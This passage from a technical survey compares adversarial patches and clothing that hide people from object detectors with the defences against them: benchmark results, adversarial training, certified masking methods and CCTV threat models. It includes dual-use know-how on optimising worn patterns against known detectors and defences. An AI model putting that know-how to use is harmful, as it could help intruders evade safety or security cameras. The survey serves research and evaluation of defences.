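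An attacker then has to influence more positions moderately instead of relying on a few with extreme values, which should be easier with a larger patch. Zhang and colleagues tested larger patches on Faster R-CNN, using the 2019 cardboard method. They first set the patch's width to one-fifth of the diagonal of the person's box, then increased that width by up to half. On a box 80 pixels wide and 200 tall, the largest increase would widen the patch from 43 to 65 pixels and more than double its area.

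At the original size, the detector's AP was 37.3% without a defence and at least 53% with clipping, even when the attacker optimised the patch through the defence. At 1.5 times the width, a patch optimised this way lowered the AP with clipping to about the same level as without it. When the patch was optimised on the undefended detector, the AP with clipping stayed above 60% at every size.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a larger patch gives the attacker more possible designs to choose from. But every patch in the test came from a file of 300 × 300 pixels, so the number of values the attacker could adjust did not change. The result could arise because a larger patch keeps more of its detail when the software shrinks it to fit the image, or because it covers more of the body.

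### Nine defences on 94,000 images

Designers of these defences had mostly tested them on different patches and detectors. Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences on the same material. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, and applied each patch to 1,000 photographs, giving 94,000 images. Their main comparison covered the nine defences below. They tested the other two, which offer mathematical guarantees, under stricter limits on the attacker. Among the nine, Zmask searches for unusually strong activity inside the detector, and Adyolo adds "patch" to the classes that a YOLO detector recognises.

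| Defence | Mean person AP under attack | Lowest AP | AP on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | – | 92.7% |
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% | 89.4% |
| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% | 91.4% |
| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 46.9% | 92.7% |
| LGS | 71.6% | 29.6% | 86.6% |
| Adyolo | 63.1% | 26.6% | 92.7% |
| SAC | 60.9% | 20.6% | 92.7% |
| Jedi | 58.9% | 19.0% | 87.9% |
| Zmask | 56.7% | 6.4% | 91.0% |
| DIFFender | 56.2% | 12.0% | 86.6% |

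The three best defences recovered roughly three-quarters of the loss. NutNet had the highest mean and by far the best worst-case result. PAD was almost as good on average but took about 30 seconds per image, so one second of video at 25 frames per second would take more than 12 minutes.

A defence can also make a detector less accurate under attack than it would be with no defence. Under attack, YOLOv7 had an AP of 65.1% with no defence, 63.7% with NutNet and 56.5% with DIFFender. NutNet also lowered this detector's AP on clean images by more than 8 percentage points.

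More accurate patch masks did not always lead to better detection. Against one natural-looking patch, NAPGuard's masks had an IoU of 35% with the true patch area, compared with 13% for NutNet's, but person AP was 74.0% with NAPGuard and 81.3% with NutNet. A mask that includes some background or misses part of the patch can still stop the attack.

**Natural-looking patches.** Most defences improved AP only slightly against these. The person was nevertheless easier to detect than with a stronger patch, as this selection of results shows:

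| Patch | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | NutNet | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.6% | 48.8% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 73.6% |
| 2019 cardboard type | 33.9% | 52.4% | 74.4% | 72.3% | 68.4% |
| NatPatch | 73.5% | 73.5% | 81.3% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Made with a diffusion model | 71.2% | 71.4% | 74.0% | 81.3% | 84.6% |

SAC had almost no effect on the last two patches, but AP was still about 20 percentage points higher for them than for the cardboard type with SAC applied. Designing them for appearance had weakened them so much that they hid people less well than the cardboard type, even though they evaded SAC.

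Zheng and colleagues' 540 photographed frames show 30 printed patches at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, or only 18 frames per patch. The attacks weakened with distance. The defences did worst when the patch was within 30° of facing the camera, with AP scores 30–50% lower than at other angles. LGS and NAPGuard removed the patches in the examples shown, but PAD did worse than many of the other defences because it often mistook people for patches.

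The defences worked better in bright light. Camera noise might explain part of this, since Kumar and Agarwal found that adding noise raised the success rate of patches against the ResNet-18 classifier from 46% to 77–78%. But poor light does not always help the attacker. In the *AdvReal* tests, it greatly weakened the newest clothing pattern at four metres.

**Adaptive attacks.** The benchmark's main results come from patches optimised on undefended detectors. When Zheng and colleagues designed attacks against the defences themselves, SAC was easy to bypass. NutNet was more vulnerable than DIFFender, whose random noise makes an attack harder to optimise. Jedi and Zmask held up better, because removing the properties they detect from a patch also weakened its attack.

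PAD's performance hardly dropped, but the test was weak. The attack could not use gradients through PAD's segmentation model, so it only required the patch to resemble its surroundings and did not optimise it against PAD's output. PAD is also slow to test. A thousand trial runs would take about eight hours, which would be inconvenient for a benchmark but would not stop a determined attacker.

### One outfit against nine defences

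Zhang and colleagues' experiment with larger patches led them to test clothing, since few people could carry a very large board unnoticed. In a study published in October 2025, they optimised one pattern against three versions of Faster R-CNN: the ordinary detector, one with feature norm clipping, and one with adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. They printed this pattern on a shirt and trousers, and made three other outfits that each targeted only one version.

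The researchers filmed two people turning in a circle in each outfit, then ran the frames through the undefended detector and nine defences. Three are new here. IDBD combines entropy with steepness, APE clips unusual features where it suspects a patch, and UDF adds an optimised frame to the image. The table gives the share of frames in which each outfit succeeded.

| Defence | Made for the undefended detector | Made for adversarial training | Made for clipping | Made for all three |
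|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 76.6% | 7.8% | 64.8% |
| Feature norm clipping | 95.3% | 46.9% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| LGS | 28.1% | 78.9% | 13.3% | 82.8% |
| IDBD | 25.0% | 50.8% | 56.3% | 69.5% |
| UDF | 72.7% | 71.1% | 33.6% | 81.3% |
| Jedi | 78.9% | 83.6% | 96.9% | 87.5% |
| APE | 92.2% | 65.6% | 75.0% | 94.5% |
| SAC | 96.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 96.1% |
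| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 96.1% |

The outfit made for all three versions succeeded in at least 64.8% of frames against every defence, but adaptation mattered much more against some defences than others. The outfit made for the undefended detector succeeded in only 5.5% of frames against adversarial training, 28% against LGS and 25% against IDBD. Any of these three defences would have protected an operator fairly well against a wearer who did not expect it.

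SAC and NAPGuard failed even against attacks that were not adapted to them. Attack success rates were the same as for the undefended detector in every column, so the defences apparently did not change the outcome in any frame, presumably because they did not detect the clothing as a patch. In rendered scenes, SAC also lowered AP for figures wearing a harmless random pattern from 88.5% to 48.5%, which suggests that it removed too much of the wearer.

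The combined outfit also worked against defences that were not used to optimise it. For example, its success rate against LGS was 82.8%, almost three times that of the outfit made for the undefended detector. As with filters and purifiers, the attacker may not need to know exactly which defence is in use.

Tests in rendered scenes predicted some of the filmed results poorly. Against the combined pattern, Jedi had the highest AP of any defence in rendered scenes, at 17.2%, but ranked fifth of nine on film. LGS had an AP of 0.9% against the rendered pattern made for the undefended detector, yet on film it revealed the wearer in 72% of frames.

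### Why the two studies differ

Several of these defences look useful in the benchmark but nearly useless in the clothing study. Only four defences, SAC, NAPGuard, LGS and Jedi, appear in both studies. The clothing study did not test NutNet or PAD, which had the highest AP in the benchmark. The studies also use different measures, with the benchmark reporting AP and the clothing study reporting ASR.

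The size of the pattern is probably the most important difference. Zheng and colleagues found that larger patches were easier to locate but that defences recovered less AP against them. Blanking out a square on the chest leaves most of the person visible, but blanking out a shirt and trousers leaves the detector little more than a head, hands and shoes to find.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, with adaptive attacks on the same ordinary Faster R-CNN. They tested the cardboard patch on people in photographs and the AdvTexture clothing on rendered figures.

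| Defence | AP with the cardboard patch | AP with AdvTexture clothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 0.2% |
| NAPGuard | 47.0% | 2.2% |
| SAC | 57.7% | 0.3% |
| Jedi | 64.4% | 2.3% |

Jedi recovered 27 percentage points against the patch but only 2 against the clothing. The attacker had adapted to the defence in both cases, so adaptation alone cannot explain the gap.

Whether the attacker adapts to the defence still matters, because the benchmark's 77% and the clothing study's 64.8% come from tests with different attackers. The fairest comparison with the benchmark's main results is the outfit made for the undefended detector. Against that outfit, the defences ranged from quite effective to useless.

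The clothing study had only two wearers, which is enough to show that an outfit can defeat nine defences but too few to estimate how often it would do so on other people and in other places. All nine success rates were above 80% when the wearer faced the camera at four metres, and above 20% at every distance tested when averaged over all angles. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/128, which would fit 64 frames of each wearer.

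Results also change with the garment, so a test on one outfit is a poor guide to how a defence will do on another. Zhang, Chang and colleagues ran several defences on existing videos of AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothing, both made for the undefended detector. With LGS, AP was 0.4% for AdvTexture and 98.8% for AdvCaT. With SAC, it was 60.8% for AdvTexture and 5.9% for AdvCaT. Jedi reached 80.4% and 92.9%, far better than its results on the October 2025 outfits would suggest.

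Their own defence, ASD, tries to deal with both large patterns and adaptive attackers. It uses a wavelet transform, which measures contrast between neighbouring areas at several sizes, and blurs any region where the contrast is too high. The image then goes to an adversarially trained detector. The idea is that an attacker who lowers the contrast to avoid the blurring will be left with a faint pattern, which adversarial training handles well. These are the AP figures under adaptive attack:

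| Defence | Cardboard patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASD alone | 58.8% | 15.9% | 4.7% |
| Adversarial training alone | 55.5% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Both | 88.0% | 70.1% | 54.6% |

The combination works much better than either part and takes 57 milliseconds per image on a consumer graphics card, about 2.5 times as long as the detector alone. However, the theory behind it has a gap. Zhang, Chang and colleagues prove that changing each pixel by at most ε produces wavelet values of at most 2ⁱε at level i, where higher levels measure broader contrasts. They then assume the reverse, that small wavelet values mean a small change to the image. A broad, flat area of colour can differ greatly from the original clothing and still have wavelet values of zero everywhere except near its edges. None of their three adaptive attacks on ASD specifically searched for such patterns.

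## Training on patches and provable guarantees

Most of the defences above alter the image before the detector analyses it, whereas adversarial training changes the detector itself so that it can find the person with the pattern still in view. This adds no computation per frame, but it does not guarantee that a new pattern will fail. Certified defences can prove that a pattern will fail, but only for patches up to a stated size.

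### Training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights θ to make its loss L small. The loss measures how far the model's output f_θ(x) is from the correct answer y. Adversarial training builds an attack into this process:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with |δ| ≤ ε

The inner part searches for the change δ that raises the loss most on image x. The outer part adjusts the weights to keep the average loss over the training images low despite these changes. In practice, the software alternates between the two, attacking the current model for a few steps, updating the weights on the attacked images, and then attacking the updated model.

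This training only prepares the model for changes within the limit. A common choice is ε = 4, far below the changes that a printed pattern makes. A model that resists the small changes may also resist some of the large ones, but nothing in the formula requires it to. The version for patches adds a mask M and a much higher limit, β:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ ⊙ M), y) ], with |δ ⊙ M| ≤ β

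Attacking the model again at every training step takes a lot of computation. An alternative is to make a set of patches once and reuse it. In *IPG*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) build such a set faster with incremental patch generation, which optimises a patch on a small random batch of photographs, saves it and continues with another batch. This produced 25 patches in 113 hours, while the usual method took 49 hours to make one.

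Lee and colleagues then trained the YOLOv5 detector on images with 50 of these patches. The patches' success rate fell from 62.1% to 16.2%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. But when they optimised new patches against the retrained detector, the success rate was 58.8%. This drop of about 3 percentage points suggests that the detector had mostly learned to cope with the patches in the training set, although they describe it as a significant gain in the model's inherent robustness.

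### PBCAT

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, wanted a single training method that would work against both patches and clothing. The name stands for patch-based composite adversarial training. For each training photograph, the software does the following:

1. It decides at random, with even odds, whether to put a patch on each object. The patch area is a square at a random position near the middle of the object's box, with sides 28% as long as the box's diagonal. If the position were fixed, the detector could learn to work out the box from the patch.
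2. It divides the square into 64 smaller squares, measures how strongly the pixels in each one affect the loss, and keeps the most influential half.
3. It changes the pixels in the remaining squares by up to 64 levels, and every pixel in the image by up to 4 levels, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. It updates the detector's weights to lower the loss on the altered image. A single calculation gives the directions for both the attack and the update, which saves most of the usual cost.

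Li and colleagues compared this with ordinary training and with training on bounded perturbations alone. They pasted the cardboard-type patch onto people in the Inria photographs and put the clothing on rendered figures. The attacker optimised each pattern against the trained detector. The table gives AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Training | 2019 cardboard type | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
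|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | Bounded perturbations | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | PBCAT | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| FCOS | Ordinary | 53.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| FCOS | Bounded perturbations | 29.9% | 30.1% | 17.7% |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0% | 55.1% | 26.0% |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| DN-DETR | Bounded perturbations | 23.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
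| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3% | 16.8% | 56.8% |

Training on bounded perturbations helped Faster R-CNN against all three patterns. But it made FCOS worse against the patch and did not help DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, against clothing. PBCAT did best in every case, although its results against clothing ranged from 17% to 60%.

The parts of the method matter in a surprising way. When Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on square patches alone, its AP was 35.4% against the cardboard-type patch and below 2% against both kinds of clothing, no real improvement on ordinary training. Adding the faint change to the whole image raised these figures to 72.8% for the patch, 24.9% for AdvTexture and 19.5% for AdvCaT. Choosing the most influential squares then accounted for most of the remaining gain against clothing. (The paper's tables disagree slightly on the final AdvTexture figure, giving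 60.2% in one place and 63.3% in another.)

Training on larger patches did not make the detector more robust to adversarial clothing. With 16 squares per patch, doubling the patch's width during training cut AP against AdvTexture from 50.8% to 24.6%. Li and colleagues suspect that a large, strong patch destroys so much of the object that the detector has little left to learn from.

PBCAT took 44 hours to train on eight consumer graphics cards, while training on bounded perturbations alone took 34. AP fell from 96.2% to 95.4% on clean Inria photographs but rose from 86.4% to 92.5% on clean rendered scenes. The wavelet defence ASD, combined with adversarial training, did better against the patch and AdvTexture and slightly worse against AdvCaT, but it adds a filtering step to every frame.

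Li and colleagues did not train a YOLO detector because their method starts from a network that has already had adversarial training on ImageNet, and no such network exists for the YOLO designs. This is a serious gap, since YOLO is so common in practice. Their video evidence is also thin. They ran the detector on four existing videos of AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothing and report that it found the wearer in most frames, but they give no rate, and the designers had not optimised the clothes against PBCAT.

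A stronger attack could also lower any of the figures in the table. In the clothing study described earlier, adversarial training worked well only until an outfit was designed to fool the trained detector.

### How double masking proves a label correct

A proof has to hold for every possible pattern. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) achieved this for image classifiers by covering parts of the image with blank masks. The method works with any classifier and assumes one patch, up to a known size, with any content and at any position.

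For a 224 × 224 pixel image and a patch of at most 32 × 32 pixels, or about 2% of the area, the defence uses 36 masks in six rows of six, each 64 × 64 pixels. Neighbouring masks start at most 33 pixels apart. A patch that begins inside one mask but extends beyond its right edge must begin at least 33 pixels from that mask's left edge. The next mask has started by that point and is wide enough to cover the patch. The same holds vertically, so at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever it is.

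The defence then works as follows:

1. Classify the image under each mask separately. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the most common one. Leave it in place and add each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask. If all 36 results match the label that this mask gave alone, return that label.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common label from step 1.

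The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. There are 666 different pairs, counting each mask paired with itself. Suppose the image shows a dog, the classifier labels it "dog" under every pair, and an attacker then adds a patch that changes the label to "cat".

Let A be a mask that hides the patch. The clean and patched images differ only inside the patch, so they are identical once A is applied. The classifier therefore outputs "dog" with A alone or with A and any second mask.

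- Step 1 cannot return "cat", because all 36 labels would have to be "cat", and A gives "dog".
- Step 2 cannot return "cat" either. Suppose a mask B leaves the patch visible and gives "cat". The defence adds every mask to B, including A. With A and B together the patch is hidden, so the answer is "dog". The results do not all match, and the defence rejects B's label.
- Step 3 could return "cat" only if "cat" were the most common label. In that case A's label, "dog", would differ from the most common one, so step 2 would have tested A. It would have found "dog" under every second mask and returned "dog" before reaching step 3.

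The defence must therefore return "dog". The argument does not depend on what the patch looks like or how the attacker made it, so knowing the defence does not help the attacker.

Whether the condition holds depends on the image, and a tester needs the clean image and its true label to check it. Certified accuracy is therefore the share of images in a labelled test set that meet the condition. It is an estimate of how well the system will resist attacks in use, but an operator cannot use it to determine whether a particular new frame is safe.

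Xiang and colleagues used a vision transformer as the classifier and certified 62.1% of ImageNet test images against a patch covering 2% of the image. Accuracy on clean images was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% without the defence. The certified share fell to 46.1% for a patch of 64 × 64 pixels and 20.5% for one of 112 × 112, a quarter of the image. The defence took about 0.67 seconds per image. A version with fewer, larger masks took 0.08 seconds but certified only 44.3% against the 2% patch.

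### Later changes to cost and scope

In the worst case, PatchCleanser has to test every pair of masks, so with n masks the number of tests grows with n². *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masks, so the number of tests grows only with n. It arranges the masks so that at least k of them hide the patch wherever it is. If the labels for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common one. Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet against a 2% patch of known size, 13.4 percentage points more than PatchCleanser.

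Lyu and colleagues prove that enough masks hide the patch and calculate how many masks this takes, but they do not prove that the final vote returns the true label. Suppose k is 6, the true label is "dog", and an attacker's patch produces "cat" under all but one of the masks that leave it visible. "Dog" then appears seven times instead of six, so the defence returns the most common label, which is "cat".

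The saving in computation also depends on the number of masks. In the ImageNet test, the masks were 48 pixels wide and the patch about 32. For these sizes, the paper's formula gives 42 × 28, or 1,176, masked images, more than the 666 pairs in the PatchCleanser example.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different limit. PatchCleanser's certificate applies to a clean image, but a system in use receives images that may already contain a patch. If a patch makes the classifier label a dog as "cat", a mask that hides the patch changes the label back to "dog". The labels disagree, so the image fails the certification test, even if the defence recovers the right label.

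MRCert can certify some of these images by proving that no single further patch could change the label it returns. Restoring the original pixels under the existing patch counts as a further patch, so the proof also shows that the clean image would have the same label. The defence therefore has to allow for two patches, and it uses up to four masks at once.

Zhou and colleagues tested MRCert on attacked versions of 500 ImageNet images. Among the images where the patch fooled the ordinary classifier, MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1% with patches 16 pixels wide and 24.8% with patches 32 pixels wide. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified none.

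The wider scope somewhat reduces accuracy on clean images. MRCert certified 57.8% of them against the 16-pixel patch and 39.5% against the 32-pixel patch, while PatchCURE certified 63.5% and 53.4%. Running MRCert's certification on all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

### What the detector versions guarantee

A detector has to find an unknown number of objects, so a proof about one label per image is not enough. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, run an ordinary detector alongside a second network that only marks where objects are. Each feature in the second network depends on a small window of the image. If the windows are r pixels wide and s pixels apart, a patch p pixels wide can affect at most

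⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features in each direction, where the brackets mean rounding up. With a patch of 32 pixels, windows of 33 and a spacing of 8, the limit is 8 in each direction, or 64 features in all.

Each feature adds to the evidence that an object is present, and the software sets any negative value to zero. An attacker can therefore at most reduce the affected values to zero. An object is certified if the unaffected features are still enough to mark it for every allowed position of the patch. The system then compares the marks with the detector's boxes and raises an alert if a cluster of marks has no box.

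For a certified object, DetectorGuard guarantees that the detector will draw a box over part of the object or the system will raise an alert. It does not guarantee that the label is correct or that the box fits well. An alert may be nearly as useful as a box to a security guard watching for intruders, but false alerts are a problem. In a later test on the VOC photographs, a standard set with 20 classes of object, the system raised an alert on 5.2% of clean images. At 25 frames per second, that would be more than one false alert every second.

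Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, ran that test and removed the need for alerts. They drew 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, they blacked out each side in turn and ran the detector on the other, which gave 120 masked images. If a line does not cross the patch, one of its two masked images has no patch in it, and the detector may find the object there.

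The software then removes duplicates by discarding any box from a masked image that has more than 60% of its area inside a box from the full image. An attacker might create a false box that makes the software discard a good one. The certificate guards against this by requiring that less than 60% of the good box lies outside the object. A false box that covers more than 60% of the good box must then overlap the object too, so at least one box on the object always remains.

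ObjectSeeker thus guarantees that a box with the right label covers some part, however small, of a certified object. This is a much weaker requirement than the usual IoU of 0.5. The table gives the share of objects certified against a patch covering 1% of the image, using the YOLOR detector on VOC. Each system was set to find 80% of the objects in clean images.

| Position of the patch | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker |
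|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 32.7% | 58.9% |
| Close to the object | 25.1% | 46.7% |
| On the object | 12.0% | 18.0% |

A worn patch is always on the object, so the last row is the one that applies to clothing. ObjectSeeker's share in that row falls sharply if the box has to cover more of the object. Running the detector on all the masked images takes a lot of computing, although Xiang and colleagues estimate that eight graphics cards and further optimisation could cut the time to 40 milliseconds per image.

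### Size, number and visibility

All these guarantees depend on a maximum patch size. PatchCleanser needs that size to build its masks. ObjectSeeker uses the same masks for every patch, but its certificate still requires a maximum size because no one can certify a system against an attacker who can change the whole image.

The guarantees also assume one or very few patches. On a sample of 500 ImageNet images, PatchCleanser certified 63.2% against one patch covering 2% of the image, but 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each. Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCURE could not certify any image against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels or more.

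Finally, the patch must leave enough of the object visible. Xiang and colleagues exclude patches that cover an entire object, because not even a person could find a completely hidden object. People can still see someone wearing patterned clothing, but a masking defence has to treat every patterned pixel as if it hid the wearer.

Measuring a patch by its share of the image hides this problem. In the CCTV example, the patterned clothes cover only 0.4% of the detector's input, well within a 1% limit. But to remove a pattern that covers the torso and legs, ObjectSeeker has to black out everything below the collar, everything above the ankles, or everything on one side of a line beyond the sleeves. That leaves the detector with only the person's head, only their shoes, or no part of them to recognise.

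The wearer in that example is 100 pixels tall, so the head is about 13 pixels tall. With 30 lines across a 640-pixel image, neighbouring lines are about 21 pixels apart. In more than a third of possible positions, the nearest line above the collar would also be above the head. Smaller masks would not help, because any mask that hides the whole pattern also hides most of the person. DetectorGuard has the same problem, because its proof sets the evidence from every affected feature to zero. The theorems still hold, but they would certify hardly anyone in such an outfit.

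A guarantee against small patches could still be useful if it covered most people in view. Attackers could no longer rely on a 40 cm print and would have to wear a full outfit, which is harder to make and easier for a guard to notice. When ObjectSeeker certifies 18% of objects, the attacker may still find a small patch that works on many of the other 82%. Needing a full outfit also does little to deter attackers where nobody watches the screen, and some of the newer outfits look like ordinary camouflage.

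The usual 1% limit is also too large for distant people. In a 640 × 640 image, it allows a patch of 64 × 64 pixels, more than twice the area of the clothes in the CCTV example. A 40 cm print at the longer distance covers only about 13 × 13 pixels, which should be much easier to certify. A useful guarantee for CCTV would therefore limit the patch's size relative to the person. ObjectSeeker works with any detector, so an operator could also run it on one trained with PBCAT, though neither group tested this. The combination could provide a proof for small patches and some measured resistance to clothing.

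## Threat models for worn patterns and CCTV, and what they require of a defence

How well a defence has to work depends on who wears the pattern and what the camera is used for. A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and controls, and of their limits.

### Operators and wearers

Anyone who tries to make a detector fail is technically an "attacker", but many people who buy patterned clothing only want privacy. The artist Simon Weckert designed a shirt after Berlin police installed cameras outside the Kottbusser Tor underground station to recognise people and objects. In the 404 Media report *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (Koebler, 2026), he says such cameras can detect someone lying on the ground, which may lead police to homeless people.

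Camera networks can also record someone's movements over time. *Flok License Plate Surveillance* (Schneier, 2025) describes a lawsuit over 176 number-plate cameras in Norfolk, Virginia. According to the suit, the cameras recorded one driver 526 times between mid-February and early July, although there was no warrant for his arrest. Software that matches people from one camera to the next could produce a similar record of pedestrians.

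Operators may need reliable detection to find an intruder at a power station, count the people left in a burning building or stop a machine when someone steps too close. People the detector misses can get hurt, including the wearer, since a pattern that hides someone from a CCTV detector may also hide them from the one in a reversing lorry.

Footage doesn't show why someone is wearing an adversarial pattern, so a defence that detects intruders also detects people who want privacy. But the type of defence affects how those people are treated. If the operator trains the detector to find people in patterned clothes, it treats them the same as everyone else in view. An alarm that reports suspected patches singles them out as suspicious because of their shirt.

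### Four cases

| Case | Goal | Knowledge | Control | Chances to retry | Cost of being noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made shirt, unknown camera | Avoid automatic detection in daily life | Nothing about the camera or its software | One garment, as sold | Many, but the wearer rarely learns whether it worked | Low: stares or questions |
| Pattern tuned to a known detector | Evade one particular model | The model or a close copy | The design of the whole outfit | Unlimited in rehearsal | Depends on the place |
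| Several cameras, footage searched later | Stay out of the search results | Perhaps the cameras' positions, but not the software used later | Outfit and route | None after recording | High: a distinctive outfit is easy to trace |
| Intruder, automatic alarm and a guard | Get in before anyone responds | Whatever scouting reveals | Outfit, route and time | Few | Very high: the guard can respond at once |

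### A ready-made shirt before an unknown camera

A ready-made shirt relies on transfer because its designer does not know which cameras will film the buyer. Most public evidence about such shirts consists of demonstrations.

Weckert showed Koebler his shirt in front of a camera connected to a large screen. The software drew a green box around Koebler and labelled it "PERSON". The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of his body and came back when he took it away. This shows that the pattern worked on that detector, in that room and at that distance. Koebler was holding the shirt, so it had fewer folds than it would on a moving body, and Koebler gives no count of successes and failures. The demonstration also does not show whether the cameras at Kottbusser Tor would miss him.

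Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity specialist, presented his noRecognition patterns in August 2026 at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. According to TechSpot, he covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a camera made by Flock, a large supplier of number-plate readers. The evidence that it worked is his own statement, "We proved it was effective." One drive is hard to interpret because these cameras also make mistakes with ordinary cars. Roseville, California, reported that its Flock cameras read only 29% of plates correctly, according to Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026).

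Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) reports that Swearingen has also run 31.7 million digital tests of his patterns. He says he has beaten every model he tried, but is still looking for one pattern that works on many models at once, which a shirt would need to work against unknown cameras. Jalopnik reports that his patterns defeated 11 open-source algorithms and concludes that they can fool Flock cameras and Axon body cameras, but that conclusion does not follow from the result.

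*DarkCogswell* (hamradio.my, 2026), a blog post with second-hand results from the project, reports that full-garment patterns hid the wearer from a detector extracted from a commercial camera in 148 of 240 digital tests (61.7%), and from YOLOv5 in 90% of tests. It also reports that Swearingen subtracts the misses that a plain black garment of the same size would cause. This is the right control, but the post does not give the black garment's result for either detector.

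Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* tested garments in conditions closest to a buyer's. A reporter set up an Imou security camera, a common consumer model in Europe, to send a phone notification when it detected a human. She then walked past it without protection and in garments from several sellers. She went undetected in all the garments from two of them, AntiAI Clothing and Yelo Pomelo. But a different program, which estimates body position from an image, still found her in the clothes. The review covers one tester and one security camera, and doesn't give the number of trials. A missing notification is also weaker evidence than a missing detection box, because a camera's app may limit how often it sends alerts.

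The best measurements on commercial products come from cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether four car models from popular US brands still recognised stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs with printed patches on them. They had optimised the patches on publicly available vision models, as the designer of a ready-made shirt must also do.

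In 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and source model, the attack had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the papers that introduced the attacks reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models. Poor reimplementations do not explain the gap, because when Wang and colleagues repeated the original tests, their versions of the three attacks succeeded in 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of cases, compared with published rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%.

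The remaining two combinations worked every time. For one of them, the original paper had reported a transfer rate below 20%, so tests on research models both overestimated and underestimated success against commercial products. A low average gives an operator little reassurance, because their own product may be one of the few that fail completely. The percentages don't apply to clothing, because signs are flat and stay still.

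In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, Schneier (2026) worries that people will rely on untested clothes and says that new software could break a pattern that once worked. Daniel Preuß of the German clothing label Urban Privacy says that no garment can guarantee immunity, according to Ynetnews' *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* (2026). The print on a shirt is fixed, and its owner usually cannot tell when a software update has made it useless.

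### A pattern tuned to a known detector

An attacker who knows the product can buy the same camera, or download the same detector if it is public. If the hamradio.my post is right about the extracted detector, even the model in a closed product may not stay secret. The attacker can then film an outfit at home and keep changing the print for as long as money and patience allow. The laboratory results for clothing belong to this case, including the outfit that succeeded in at least 64.8% of filmed frames against each of nine defences.

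An operator should not count the camera's own compression as protection, because a pattern that works in the attacker's rehearsal already works despite that compression. Attackers can also obtain any defence that a company sells to many customers and include it in the rehearsal.

The attacker still can't control the weather, the exact pose in each frame or the operator's confidence threshold. Making a physical pattern also takes skill. Two Six Technologies' *Physical adversarial attacks vs the sim to real gap* describes two designs that a researcher optimised in simulation, one of duct tape and one of cardboard squares. Both failed when he made and photographed them, because the simulation did not capture how materials bend and cast shadows on a body.

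Operators cannot prepare for tuned patterns by collecting published ones. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns offline so that camera operators cannot train on them, and he generates a separate pattern for each garment in his first limited run. A defence that recognises only familiar patterns would be weak against these. The operator, or an independent tester, has to optimise new patterns against the complete system and repeat the test after each major update.

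### A wearer who crosses several cameras

A person who walks past a camera appears in many frames, and the detector may need only one good one. Suppose a shirt has an ASR of 80% per frame and the camera records 20 frames of the wearer. If each frame were an independent trial, the chance that the detector missed all of them would be

0.8²⁰ = 0.012

or about 1%. The detector would find the wearer at least once in almost 99% of cases.

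Neighbouring frames are not independent, however. At 25 frames per second, 20 frames last 0.8 seconds, and in that time the pose, light and distance barely change. If the pattern works in one frame, it will probably work in the next. A simple way to include this is to let p be the chance of a miss in the first frame and q the chance that another miss follows a miss. The chance of missing the wearer in all n frames is then

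p · qⁿ⁻¹

With p = 0.8 and n = 20, the result depends heavily on q:

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Wearer missed in all 20 frames |
|---|---|
| 80% (independent frames) | 1.2% |
| 90% | 10.8% |
| 95% | 30.2% |
| 98% | 54.5% |

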